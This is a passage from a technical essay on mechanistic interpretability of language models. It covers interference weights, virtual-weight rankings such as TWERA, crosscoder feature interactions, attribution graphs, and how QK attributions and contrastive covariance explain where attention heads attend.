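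The rebuilt circuit is good evidence that the account of parts and organisation was right. It doesn't test whether descriptions of the parts alone would be enough, because the person who set the weights already knew the organisation. Vision may also be an easier case. A curve consists of short lines at slightly different angles, so someone could guess the wiring from the labels "line" and "curve". The labels "country" and "city" don't indicate whether an attention head will match a country with its own cities or with foreign ones.

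Descriptions of single parts can still explain a lot about a network's behavior. Kästner and Crook also discuss CLIP, which would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck the word "phone" on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. This finding is about single neurons, although the prediction also assumes that later layers treat the image and the word alike.

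The mechanist position is about what an explanation must contain, so a mechanist could accept either answer on whether someone could deduce the organisation from the parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations detailed enough to run, like pseudocode that a programmer could turn into a program. A list of features fails this standard because it has no instructions for getting from one feature to the next. This shows that the list is incomplete, but not that no one could deduce the missing instructions from it.

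Kästner and Crook cite Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle, which implies that systems able to do complex tasks efficiently should converge on similar functional organisation. If so, training on one task would seldom produce both a matching network and a swapping network, and descriptions of parts would be good evidence about relations without strictly determining them. Kästner and Crook use the principle to argue that findings about one model may transfer to others. This reason for optimism is theoretical, and it is also open to Yao and colleagues' complaint that researchers rarely check whether a model's geometry recurs across training runs.

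### Doubts about the parts themselves

All of this assumes that a network has parts with stable descriptions. In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) sees no good reason to believe that it does, at least if the descriptions are meant to link parts of the network to parts of the world. He grants that patterns of activation represent things in a functional sense, meaning that they have identifiable effects on behaviour, but he doubts that single units stand for particular aspects of whatever the network models. Duede thinks that deep networks are highly idealised models, like a lattice gas model, in which points moving on a grid reproduce the large-scale flow of a fluid without corresponding to the fluid's real constituents. In a linear regression, by contrast, nearly every variable refers to something the researcher measured.

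He considers a strong form of holism, on which every weight helps to represent every content and only the entire function represents anything. This is not quite his own thesis, but he takes from it the lesson that nobody should expect a unit to have a definite content, because adding a layer, changing the training data slightly or simply retraining would alter what every unit contributes. If he is right, units have no stable descriptions that could determine the relations between them.

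The argument is stronger for some descriptions than for others. Changing one weight in the last layer leaves the activation of every earlier unit unchanged and alters only what those units contribute to the output. A description of what activates an earlier unit would still be true after that change, though retraining might make it false. The strong form of holism is also hard to reconcile with Lee and colleagues' finding that swapping a few dimensions of two keys redirects attention from one box to another. Duede could reply that this is representation in the functional sense, which he accepts. Either way, his argument is about the content of parts, and he gives no reason to think that a complete specification of the network would leave relations undetermined.

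Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, starts from features instead of units and believes that many of them are real. He thinks there is good evidence that directions encode much of the information a network uses. He doubts that they encode nearly all of it, or that every direction has one meaning a person could grasp. A long enough list of features would fully account for the computation only if both were true. Smith worked on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind when he wrote this, and he does not think they are useless.

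One of his objections is that a feature's meaning depends on how the network uses it, which may vary from one circuit to another. In some small language models, he found features that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. The texts that most strongly activated these features suggested something narrower, so a labeller working from those texts would have missed the features' role in the circuit.

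Another objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can follow a rule tacitly, without representing it. A chess engine may choose a move because a deep search favoured it, even if no internal state encodes that reason. The QK matrix of the head that singles out foreign cities is plausibly similar. No feature in the residual stream has to mean "countries attend to cities elsewhere", because the matrix produces that effect from the vectors it receives. Smith suggests that circuits may be more basic than features, and that features may sometimes be only a by-product of circuits.

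These objections have different consequences for the missing relations. If use settles meaning, a good description of a feature already mentions other parts of the network, so better labels would include what today's labels leave out. If the rule is tacit, there is no feature to add to the list, and the researcher has to describe the matrix. Neither objection shows that features, matrices and arrangement together would be insufficient. Smith also agreed, in reply to a reader, that it is hard to design an experiment that tests the claim about directions separately from the claim that people can interpret them.

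### Choosing the parts

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) points out that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the model, such as a direction, and for what it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first a vehicle and the second a content. A label names a content, so a list of labels leaves out the vehicles and the matrices that multiply them, such as QK matrices. Two models could therefore represent all the same things but have little else in common.

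Williams and colleagues also question whether a network has one correct set of parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms without treating one level as the real one, and choose a level based on what they want to explain. Sparse autoencoders raise the same issue, because the experimenter's settings affect how finely they divide a model's features, and researchers have no principled way to choose between the results. Those who believe there is a true list of parts see this as a defect. Williams and colleagues would instead judge a decomposition by how well it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

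Some relations then depend on the choice of parts, as with the two equally correct sets of features for the swapping network. The attention pattern does not, so any acceptable decomposition has to reproduce it. Researchers could even choose the decomposition with the simplest relations, for instance the one with the fewest large pair terms. They might then be able to predict attention well from descriptions of those parts, but only because they had used the QK matrix to choose the parts.

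## Reading connections from the weights of small models

Direct connections between features at the same position are simpler than attention because they don't involve a QK matrix. A transcoder feature's encoder vector determines what activates it, and its decoder vector is what it adds to the residual stream. The virtual weight between two features is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. If these are (2, 1) and (1, 3), the virtual weight is 5, so each unit of the earlier feature's strength adds 5 to the later feature's input, apart from normalisation, whatever the text.

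A researcher who had both vectors for every feature could therefore calculate all of these connections. Superposition makes it harder to learn from them how the network works, because it creates connections that don't help with the network's task, and some of these are large.

### How interference weights arise

Suppose a network must copy the strength of each of three features to that feature's own output, but has only two dimensions to represent them. The ideal weights are 1 from each feature to its own output and 0 to the other two. But three vectors in a plane can't all be at right angles to each other, and the most even arrangement puts them 120 degrees apart. The virtual weight from each feature to its own output is then still 1, but the weights to the other two are −0.5. These −0.5s are interference weights, which exist only because the features share too few dimensions.

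The negative connections between features often cause no error. Suppose each output passes through a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. One active feature of strength 1 gives outputs of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which the ReLU turns into the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. If two features are active at once, their outputs are 0.5 each instead of 1. The average error stays small as long as features are rarely active together.

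Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained a network like this with 100 features in 20 dimensions, each feature active 2% of the time. To tell real weights from interference, they estimated how much removing each virtual weight would raise the network's loss (its average error). They also trained a second copy from a different random start. The real weights were clearly positive in both copies, but an interference weight's size in one copy did not predict its size in the other.

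In that network, a researcher could have found most of the real weights by looking for large ones. Size is a less reliable guide in real language models. In an earlier study of a one-layer language model, Anthropic researchers found a feature for base64 text (data encoded as letters and digits). The connections that made sense for this feature overlapped in size with those that did not. Olah and colleagues reproduced the overlap by training a network to imitate a more complicated circuit, with 128 features in 16 dimensions. They had to search for settings that gave a realistic pattern, and the pattern did not last when they trained the network to convergence. They ask readers to treat the note like a colleague's account of preliminary experiments at a lab meeting.

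The note also gives a small example relevant to whether a network is the sum of its circuits. Two features share one dimension, one pointing up and the other down, and the network has to double both, which it can do with a single weight of 2. If the shared weight were the sum of the weights each circuit needs, it would be 4. Olah and colleagues think that shared weights may often behave more like a maximum than a sum.

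### A one-layer language model with every connection written out

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a transformer trained on real text. The model has one layer, four attention heads, a residual stream of 256 dimensions, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters. They left out normalisation, so every path through the model is a fixed product of matrices. They also trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to stand in for the MLP.

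They then multiplied the matrices to get a virtual weight for every connection between tokens, positions, features and output scores, about 331 million in total. About 105 million of these are QK pair terms for the four heads. With the transcoder's error added back, the expanded model computes exactly what the original does.

The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which appears in capitals in the title of an academic paper. After "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". Three paths contribute to this prediction, one directly from the current token and its position, one through attention and one through the MLP. The highest-scoring continuation is " Mrs" on the direct path, "ely" on the attention path and "ATION" on the MLP path. The model predicts "E" because it is the only continuation that scores fairly well on all three, so a description of any single path would have led to the wrong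 prediction.

The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to an output score is the one for "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set, so whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

Turner and colleagues measure each virtual weight in two ways. Its *effectiveness* is an estimate of how much the model's output probabilities would change without it, averaged over about 537 million tokens. For a weight that leads directly to an output score, the formula is:

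effectiveness = ½ × w² × the average of s² × p × (1 − p)

Here w is the virtual weight, s is the strength of the source and p is the probability the model assigns to the target token. If p is close to zero whenever the source is active, a large weight has almost no effect. For sources of equal strength, a weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.5 has about 280 times the effect of a weight of 3 to a token with probability 0.0001.

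The *helpfulness* of a weight is the average rise in loss from ablating it. A positive value means the weight improves the model's predictions, and a negative value means it harms them. Helpfulness is the more direct test of whether a weight is interference, but it takes a lot of computation to measure for weights that do not lead straight to the output. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it takes a lot of text to find out which effect is larger.

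The weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful and about a thousandth as effective as the best weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, the top two went to "T" and "E", and others near the top also went to plausible endings in capitals.

A feature's largest weights sometimes fit what it responds to. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights favour the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Another responds mainly to the ends of words in French and other European languages, but its largest weights are to Arabic script. Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size moved the Arabic tokens down the list, but some harmful weights stayed near the top among helpful ones.

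### Connections that have to be read together

Even a correct list of weights can be hard to interpret. For example, one feature is strongly active on line breaks inside repeated declarations of the kind common in Java code. Yet its largest positive input weights come from positions in the text, and its weight from the line-break token is small. Its strongest negative weights come from tokens for other kinds of white space.

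Position reaches the feature both through these weights and through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel. Together they supply at most about 30% of the input the feature needs to become active, so a researcher who saw only these weights might wrongly conclude that the feature tracks position. The rest of that input comes through attention from earlier tokens such as "public", which indicate that the text is code. Line breaks and other white space both receive this input, but the negative weights keep the feature inactive on the other white space, leaving it active on line breaks.

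Each direct weight from position is an accurate description of its own connection, but its contribution can be judged only alongside the weights that cancel it. How much those weights matter depends on where the heads attend. Nobody could have worked out what the feature does by examining its largest connections one at a time.

### How many of the connections matter

Interference would be a minor problem if researchers could delete it and keep a short list of real connections. Turner and colleagues tried this by removing virtual weights, starting with the least effective. Removing 70% raised the loss on new text by about 0.01 nats per token, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. (A nat is a unit of information, and the model's loss is 4.94 nats per token lower than it would be if it guessed every token with equal probability.) Removing weights by size instead raised the loss much more.

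The remaining 15% is still about 50 million connections, while the original model has only 2.9 million parameters. When the team kept only 1% of the connections, roughly the original's parameter count, performance became much worse.

They also estimated the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights. On average, 47.6% of them improved the model's predictions, and about 13% had no effect. The 47.6% figure probably overstates how many matter, because a weight whose true effect is nearly zero will appear helpful about half the time by chance. Even when they counted only weights whose effect was statistically distinguishable from zero, helpful weights still made up tens of percent of the total.

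Most of those help very little. The most helpful 2.43% of all weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness in the sample, and the top 13.6% account for 99%. Keeping only the top 2.43% would leave about 8 million connections, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues are unsure which percentage is the better guide, partly because these totals add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together may have a different effect.

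Another problem with deleting virtual weights is that each parameter of the original model contributes to many of them, so no change to the original parameters would remove just one. The pruned model is a different network and might not fit into 256 dimensions.

In a separate sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were all helpful, and in each family of connections the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. In the middle of the range, helpful and harmful weights are equally effective, and only the compute-intensive test can separate them.

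### Why ranking connections takes data

The virtual weight between two features follows from their vectors, but its effectiveness also depends on the text the model processes. Before Turner and colleagues devised their measure, *Circuit Tracing* compared the virtual weights between transcoder features of an 18-layer model with which features were ever active together in about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest millionth of positive weights, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. The sample may have missed the texts on which those connections matter, so this suggests interference but doesn't prove it.

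*Circuit Tracing* offers two corrections. Expected residual attribution (ERA) multiplies the virtual weight by the source feature's average strength, counting only tokens on which the target is also active. Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) gives more importance to tokens on which the target is strongly active:

TWERA = virtual weight × (average of source × target) ÷ (average of target)

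Suppose the target is active on 10 tokens out of 1,000, with strength 1 on each. One source has a virtual weight of 5 to the target but is never active on those ten tokens, so its TWERA is 0. Another has a virtual weight of 0.5 and is active at strength 2 on eight of the ten. The average of source times target is then 0.016 and the average of the target is 0.01, so the TWERA is 0.5 × 0.016 / 0.01 = 0.8.

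In the 18-layer model, a feature that promotes the names of games had large virtual weights to many features with no obvious connection to games. Sorting by TWERA removed many of these features and kept sensible ones, such as a feature for ultimate frisbee. Another approach is to study only features active on a narrow set of texts. For addition problems in Claude 3.5 Haiku, this left a readable pattern, in which a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 feeds into features for sums that end in 5.

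Both approaches use facts about which features are active together, which cannot be worked out from how often each feature is active. Two features that are each active on 1% of tokens might always be active together or never. A label and a frequency for each feature would not show how often they coincide, but a researcher could find out by comparing complete records of the tokens on which each is active.

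TWERA can also change the ranking too much. *Circuit Tracing* reports that some extremely small virtual weights get high values because the features they connect are so often active together. *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that TWERA's dependence on a particular dataset limits its reliability as a purely weight-based method.

ERA and TWERA can also miss inhibitory connections. If one feature always prevents another from becoming active, the two are never active together, so both measures are zero, just as they are for two unrelated features. Yet the connection may be essential to the model's behaviour. Turner and colleagues partly avoid this problem by calculating whether the target feature would have become active without the weight, which depends on how the network responds to a change rather than on which features occurred together.

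*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) treats interference between features in a similar way. One of its measures multiplies the overlap between two features' directions by the average product of their strengths. Two features can therefore overlap a lot without interfering if they are never active at the same time.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) is more optimistic about reading weights directly, at least in vision transformers, which process images. It argues that the weights of a cross-layer transcoder (one whose features can add to the outputs of several later layers) give a global view of how concepts interact, because they are the same for every input. That is an advantage over studying inputs one at a time, but constancy alone doesn't make a connection meaningful, since the weight from "IN" to "utions" is also the same for every input.

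Therefore, we cannot tell which connections are interference from a description of a network that leaves out its texts. A weight that is irrelevant on the training data may matter on other data. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. They think researchers can quite likely ignore interference weights when checking whether a model's aims are safe, but they are not fully convinced and say the claim needs serious scrutiny.

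### Measuring what single features leave out

A virtual weight describes a connection between two features, but a feature's effect can also depend on which other features are active. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures this dependence in TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it reconstructs the activations at many layers from a single list of features.

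The measure comes from work on compact proofs. Running a model on every example in a dataset proves how well it performs on that dataset, but the proof is as long as the computation. A researcher who understands the model should be able to prove a good bound on its performance with less work, so a shorter proof and a tighter bound indicate better understanding. *Interactions between crosscoder features* explores what such a proof would look like if it treated each feature separately. The proof would need an error term for the interaction between features, which is the difference between what a layer does with all the active features together and the sum of what it would do with each one alone.

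For an MLP neuron, the paper keeps the feature that contributes most to the neuron's input and counts all other contributions as interaction. On average, that feature supplies only 30% of the total. When the experimenters kept only the largest feature for each second-layer neuron on each token, the model retained about 10% of its performance with the full set of features.

The measure is deliberately crude and can indicate interaction where there is none. If two features add 2 and 1 to a ReLU neuron with no other input, the output is 3, the sum of their separate effects, but the measure still counts the 1 as interaction. The team therefore also calculated Shapley-Taylor indices, which measure how far the joint effect of two features departs from the sum of their separate effects. Ablations based on the two methods gave similar results, although the indices take far more computation.

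The measure also picks out pairs that make sense. In one version of the crosscoder, the strongest pairs include a feature for "liked" with one for "loved", and two features for different kinds of comma in stories. When the team grouped features by their interactions, GPT-4o picked the missing member of a group from five candidates 66% of the time, against 20% by chance. Labels are therefore a partial guide to which features interact, but far from a complete one.

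For attention, the paper has only a first step. It splits the residual stream vector at each position into the average for that position and a part specific to the text, which the crosscoder describes with features. Because the attention score is bilinear, it becomes a sum of four terms:

| Query part | Key part | What the term describes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Mean | Whether the head attends across the whole text or mainly to the last few tokens |
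| Mean | Specific | Tokens that attract the head from any position |
| Specific | Mean | Tokens from which scores are higher overall, an effect that softmax usually removes |
| Specific | Specific | Particular pairs of features that attract or repel each other |

Only the last term involves interactions between pairs of features. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes these interactions as quite sparse, and if that holds generally, a short list of pairs might be enough to approximate a head. The evidence is one example text, in which a single pair of features at two positions interacted much more strongly than any other. The paper does not report how many pairs would be needed across many texts or test how well a head would work without the weaker pairs.

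### Whether better features would make the relations sparse

Turner and colleagues think they may have described the model with the wrong parts, so they do not conclude from their 331 million weights that it is inherently complicated. Suppose each of 100 tokens that end words raises the scores of the same 200 tokens that begin words. Describing this token by token takes 20,000 connections. With one feature for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word", the same model can be described with one connection between the features and 300 links between tokens and features.

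Turner and colleagues suspect that no better way of ranking weights would produce a much sparser model with their present features, and that progress will require better features. Their transcoder features and attention heads probably mix several roles, so there is room for improvement. Some researchers instead split a network's parameters into components, but Turner and colleagues expect similar interference between those components.

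The crosscoder experiments give this reply some support, because they show that at least some of the interaction came from the choice of features. When the team trained new crosscoders with a penalty on interactions, the largest feature's average share of a neuron's input rose from 30% to 60%, and the crosscoders rebuilt the activations almost as accurately. At a moderate penalty, the largest feature alone retained 63% of the full set's performance in the second layer, compared with 10% before. GPT-4o's labels for features from a crosscoder with a stronger penalty were about as accurate as its labels for the original features.

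The same team found a limit in a small transformer that adds numbers by combining sine and cosine waves, where each neuron needs both a sine and a cosine component. When the penalty pushed the largest feature's share past 60%, the crosscoder could no longer reconstruct the activations accurately. A description that assigns each neuron to one feature fails when the computation combines two quantities.

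Nobody has yet found features that make all of the connections in a language model sparse, even in a model with one layer. If someone does, a description of the model will still contain connections as well as features, but it will be short enough that a person could read it.

### From tiny models to large ones

The one-layer model is good evidence that interference weights exist in trained transformers. Both ends of the connection from "IN" to "utions" are tokens, so badly chosen features can't explain it. The team could also check the whole training set to confirm that the pair never occurs, which would be much harder for a large commercial model.

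The percentages are less likely to carry over. The model was trained on only about 98 million tokens, and its loss was still falling when training stopped. More training, more dimensions or a different vocabulary could all change the balance between useful weights and interference. A one-layer model also has no connections from one attention head to a later one, so it can't show how interference builds up over many layers, or how hard it is to trace a head that depends on several earlier heads.

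The methods become impractical at scale. *Circuit Tracing* describes a transcoder with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which implies hundreds of trillions of pairs of features, even without counting connections through attention. Researchers could measure helpfulness for a small sample of these pairs but not for all. Anthropic's team turned to attribution graphs of single prompts largely to avoid interference weights.

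Only one of these findings has evidence from several model sizes. In Pythia language models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, crosscoders with the interaction penalty showed much the same trade-off across sizes between concentrating a neuron's input on one feature and rebuilding the activations accurately. This result is for MLP layers, and there is no comparable result for attention.

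## Tracing why a language model attends where it does

The virtual weight between two transcoder features covers only their direct connection at one position. Influence between positions also depends on where the heads attend in the text being processed. Each attribution graph that Anthropic published in March 2025 covers one prompt and takes its attention patterns as given.

*Circuit Tracing* explains how to build such a graph. Researchers run the prompt through the model with transcoder features replacing the neurons of the MLP layers. The graph's nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the likely next tokens and the transcoder's errors. The value of an edge from one feature to another is the first feature's strength multiplied by the total weight of the linear paths between them, so a feature of strength 2 with a weight of 0.5 contributes 1. The edges into a feature add up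 to its input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers prune the graph, which typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

The edges add up only if every step between two features is linear. Attention isn't linear, because a change in the residual stream can alter where a head attends as well as what it copies. The team therefore records the attention patterns for the prompt and holds them fixed. If a head gave some word a weight of 0.9, the graph treats the head as copying 0.9 of that word's value, but doesn't show why the weight was 0.9.

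Sometimes this matters little. When a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph shows clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to their initials. "National" has hardly any effect in the graph, probably because it mainly influences the attention patterns. For other prompts, the graph misses almost everything of interest. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph shows an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, which means only that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" had already occurred. Elhage and colleagues had already explained more than that in two-layer models, and *Circuit Tracing* concedes that the case looks like a step backwards.

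The more recent *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) extends attribution graphs to the text-to-image model FLUX.1 and makes the same simplification of fixing the attention weights at their values for the input under study.

### Finding the heads and explaining their scores

The graphs did not explain why a head attends where it does, or show which of the model's many heads matter for a given edge. In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues set out to fill both gaps.

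To explain a head's attention, researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer. They then expand the head's score for two positions into terms for pairs of features, one feature from each position, and list the terms by size with a label beside each feature. They call these lists QK attributions. Each list covers one head and one pair of positions, so researchers still have to decide which lists to read.

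Head loadings help them decide. Take an edge from feature s at one position to feature t at a later position, one layer up. Each head in the layer contributes:

loading = (strength of s) × (strength of t) × (match) × (attention weight)

The match is the dot product of t's direction with the result of applying the head's OV matrix to s's direction. The attention weight is from t's position to s's position. Suppose the strengths are 2 and 3. A head with a match of 0.5 and an attention weight of 0.8 has a loading of 2 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.4. Another head has a match of 1, so it would turn s into t more effectively, but its attention weight is only 0.1, which gives it a loading of 0.6. If there are no other heads, the first carries four-fifths of the part of the edge that goes through attention, so its QK attributions are the ones to read.

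This works only for features in adjacent layers. In the older graphs, an edge could span many layers, and influence could pass through a chain of heads, each using the output of an earlier one. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a path can go through any one of the heads or bypass them all, so there are 13 routes through one layer and 13⁵, or about 371,000, through five. Counting the positions a path could pass through would make the number larger. Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by placing features at every layer, which they call checkpointing. Each edge then crosses a single layer, so it cannot contain a chain of heads.

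Checkpointing makes the MLP part of the graph worse because autoencoder features describe the residual stream without replacing the MLP layers. Edges through those layers are therefore no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied. The team also tried autoencoders on the output of each attention layer, and a transcoder-like replacement for attention layers. With both, errors built up across layers until the error terms dominated the results.

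Several heads in the same layer can still share an edge. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* that dozens of attention components affect each edge in ordinary attribution graphs, where edges span many layers. To reduce this number, they gave each head a gate for every pair of positions, either open or shut, and trained the model further to shut as many gates as possible while keeping its loss close to the original. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections and OLMo-7B kept 0.44%. Circuits for particular tasks then needed up to four times fewer heads, and the team could identify which heads produced a given edge. However, these circuits come from the retrained models, and the original models may have done the same tasks differently.

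### "Aunt Sally" and a multiple-choice question

Kamath and colleagues used head loadings and QK attributions to explain the model's prediction on the "Aunt Sally" prompt in two steps. At the first "Sally", certain heads attend to the word before it and write a feature meaning that the previous token was "Aunt". Their attention scores come mostly from pairing "first name" features at "Sally" with features for titles, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", at the earlier word. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" and copy it into the prediction. Two kinds of feature pair raise their scores, one that favours any name and one that favours the names of aunts and uncles.

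They tested the second step by steering, which means adding or subtracting a feature's direction in the model's activations. They picked heads with high loadings, about 3–10% of the model's heads, and changed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only where those heads calculate attention scores, so what the heads would copy from "Sally" stayed the same. With the features removed, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The team suspects that it had to steer so many heads because later heads compensate for those that stop attending.

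This account is still simplified. In a version of the prompt with "Aunt Mary Sue", features for "Mary" pair with features for "the token after Mary", while the aunt-and-uncle features pair with one another. The cross terms between the two groups contribute little, so the heads' scores combine at least two separate matches. The account also leaves out position, which would presumably matter in a text with several aunts.

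The multiple-choice prompt asks in what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The older graph linked the answer "B" to the "B" in the list, again without showing why the model attended there. *Circuit Tracing* had found by hand three features that are active on correct answers, and conjectured that attention heads use them to pick an option. QK attributions supported the conjecture. At the final position, a feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question pairs with "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B. Steering results were consistent with this, as the model's answer changed when the team subtracted the "correct answer" features from option B and added them to another option.

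It is less clear how the model works out which option is correct. The "correct answer" features receive input from features for 1945 as the year the war ended and from features for the end of the war in the question, but error terms hide the inputs that come from other positions.

A follow-up on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, examined these heads over a whole dataset. In a harmful context, the model often chose wrong answers because a single refusal feature on the query side kept the heads from attending to the correct option. Subtracting that feature brought accuracy back to 93%. This is better evidence than a single prompt because the same heads mattered for many questions.

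There is also evidence that "correct answer" features can't be the whole mechanism. *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, a post on LessWrong, argues that such a feature would have to mark an option as correct at the option's own final tokens, which is sometimes impossible. For example, if a prompt lists the options before the question, the model processes them before it has any information about the question. The post measures the direct effects of heads on the answer and finds signs that the mechanism is similar whether or not the model could use a "correct answer" feature. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, divide the task into choosing the content of the answer and binding that content to its letter. The tracing in Claude 3.5 Haiku explains much more about how the model gets from the right option to its letter than about how it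 chooses the option.

### Is a banana yellow?

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" to "Answer with yes or no. The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "yellow" is replaced with "red". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence of the mechanism they expected, in which the model works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with the colour in the question.

They traced the two answers backwards. "Yes" came from "correct answer" features, which received input from a feature for plausible properties of things. "No" came from features for false statements about equalities, which received input from a feature for discordant statements. Both the "plausible" and "discordant" features received strong inputs from the token "banana". These inputs included features for nouns in general and for bananas, but they did not explain why one prompt led to "plausible" and the other to "discordant".

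The features on "banana" could not have explained it. Each position draws only on itself and earlier ones, and the two prompts are identical until the colour word, so the vectors at "banana" are the same in both. The prompts can differ only in which features feed into the next step.

The difference lay in which heads attended from the colour word back to "banana". The team calls those that did so in the yellow prompt concordance heads and those that did so in the red prompt discordance heads. QK attributions showed that pairing banana with yellow raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered those of the discordance heads, while pairing banana with red did the reverse. The OV matrices of the concordance heads turn features of the banana into the "plausible" feature, while those of the discordance heads turn them into the "discordant" one.

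To test this, the team used the yellow prompt but added a "red" feature and subtracted a "yellow" one on the query side of both sets of heads. They left the features at "banana" unchanged. The concordance heads attended to "banana" less, the discordance heads attended to it more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No" at moderate steering strengths. In other experiments, scaling the output of even one head changed the answer.

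Steering had to be stronger to turn a "No" into a "Yes" through concordance heads than to turn a "Yes" into a "No" through discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, so all of them must find a match to accept it, but one mismatch is enough to reject it. A person can likewise tell that 24 × 4 is not 1,023,331 without calculating the product.

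The same heads respond to arithmetic. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether 18 + 5 = 23 and "No" when asked whether 18 + 6 = 23. At "23", the model has a feature for numbers that are 5 apart. This feature pairs with the feature for "5" or "6", and the pair affects the two sets of heads in opposite ways, as the colours did. Here too, the team found no clear sign that the model first calculates the sum.

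The heads' weights, analyzed without reference to features, fit this account. The eigenvalues of the QK matrix skew positive for concordance heads and negative for discordance heads. Roughly, positive eigenvalues raise the score for a pair of similar vectors, and negative ones lower it.

This is the closest example in a large trained model to the matching and swapping networks. Two kinds of head receive the same vectors and respond in opposite ways, so even perfect labels for every feature at "banana" and "yellow" couldn't have shown which kind would attend. The label "concordance head" would help, but only because it already describes the relation.

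The case may also be an example of tacit knowledge, a concept Smith borrowed from Dennett. If no feature at "banana" stands for the colour yellow, the information that bananas are yellow may lie partly in the QK matrices. The experiments don't settle this. The team says it still needs to find out which properties these heads can check, and exactly what their OV matrices use as input.

### Where the explanations stop

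QK attributions explain attention scores but not how positions compete for attention. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could follow the rule "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B" just by giving A higher scores than B. Somebody who examined one pair of positions at a time would miss this rule, and nobody knows how many heads use such rules.

Error terms can hide far more than one step of a computation. *Circuit Tracing* describes a malware request, written with scrambled capitals and misspellings, that Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are errors, so the graph can't show where the refusal comes from. The transcoder presumably does so badly because the prompt is unlike ordinary text, but safety researchers often want to understand unusual prompts.

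Understanding a list of pair terms depends on the labels in it, which can also be wrong. Even for addition, where researchers can check a feature on every possible problem, *Circuit Tracing* first mislabeled a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 as one for sums that end in 5. The texts that activate the feature fit both labels.

### Looking for one relation at a time

Lee and colleagues use a method called contrastive covariance, which avoids autoencoders and their errors. It starts from a relation that the researcher already suspects, such as a request for fruit matching the fruits in a list. For each query and key, they multiply every entry of the query by every entry of the key and put the products in a table. They average these tables separately for matching and non-matching keys, then subtract the second average from the first, which cancels whatever does not depend on the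 match.

Suppose that queries and keys have two entries each. The first is 1 for fruit and −1 for animals, and the second is always 1. Over equal numbers of requests for fruit and animals, the averages are:

| | First × first | First × second | Second × first | Second × second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching keys | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Non-matching keys | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Difference | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

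Only the first entry takes part in the match. In real heads, the pattern is spread over many entries, so Lee and colleagues use singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent directions. They use it to find how many dimensions the match uses and where those dimensions lie among the queries and the keys. In the heads trained on artificial data, the method recovered the right number of dimensions only when the head had enough dimensions for all the variables.

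In Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, the heads that pick out items of a requested category used a single dimension for each of five categories: fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries. Swapping these components between the key of a requested item and the key of another item moved much more attention to the wrong item than swapping five random dimensions did. Some attention stayed where it was, so the heads must use other information too.

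The method also shows how much of a score remains unexplained, which is hard to see from a list of top pairs. Lee and colleagues split the scores of one head in the task about objects in boxes into a part due to the order of appearance, a part due to the object's identity and a remainder. In their example, the two known parts left some of the scores unexplained. Each of these parts also gave some support to a wrong box, a mistake that softmax can hide.

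The drawback of the contrastive method is that the researcher must know what to look for. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to compute the colour of a banana, but found something else because QK attributions list whichever pairs are large. A contrastive test for the expected mechanism might have given a weak result without pointing to the real one. But the contrastive method averages over thousands of prompts, so a researcher using it is less likely to mistake a peculiarity of one prompt for a general rule.

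### Rules instead of examples

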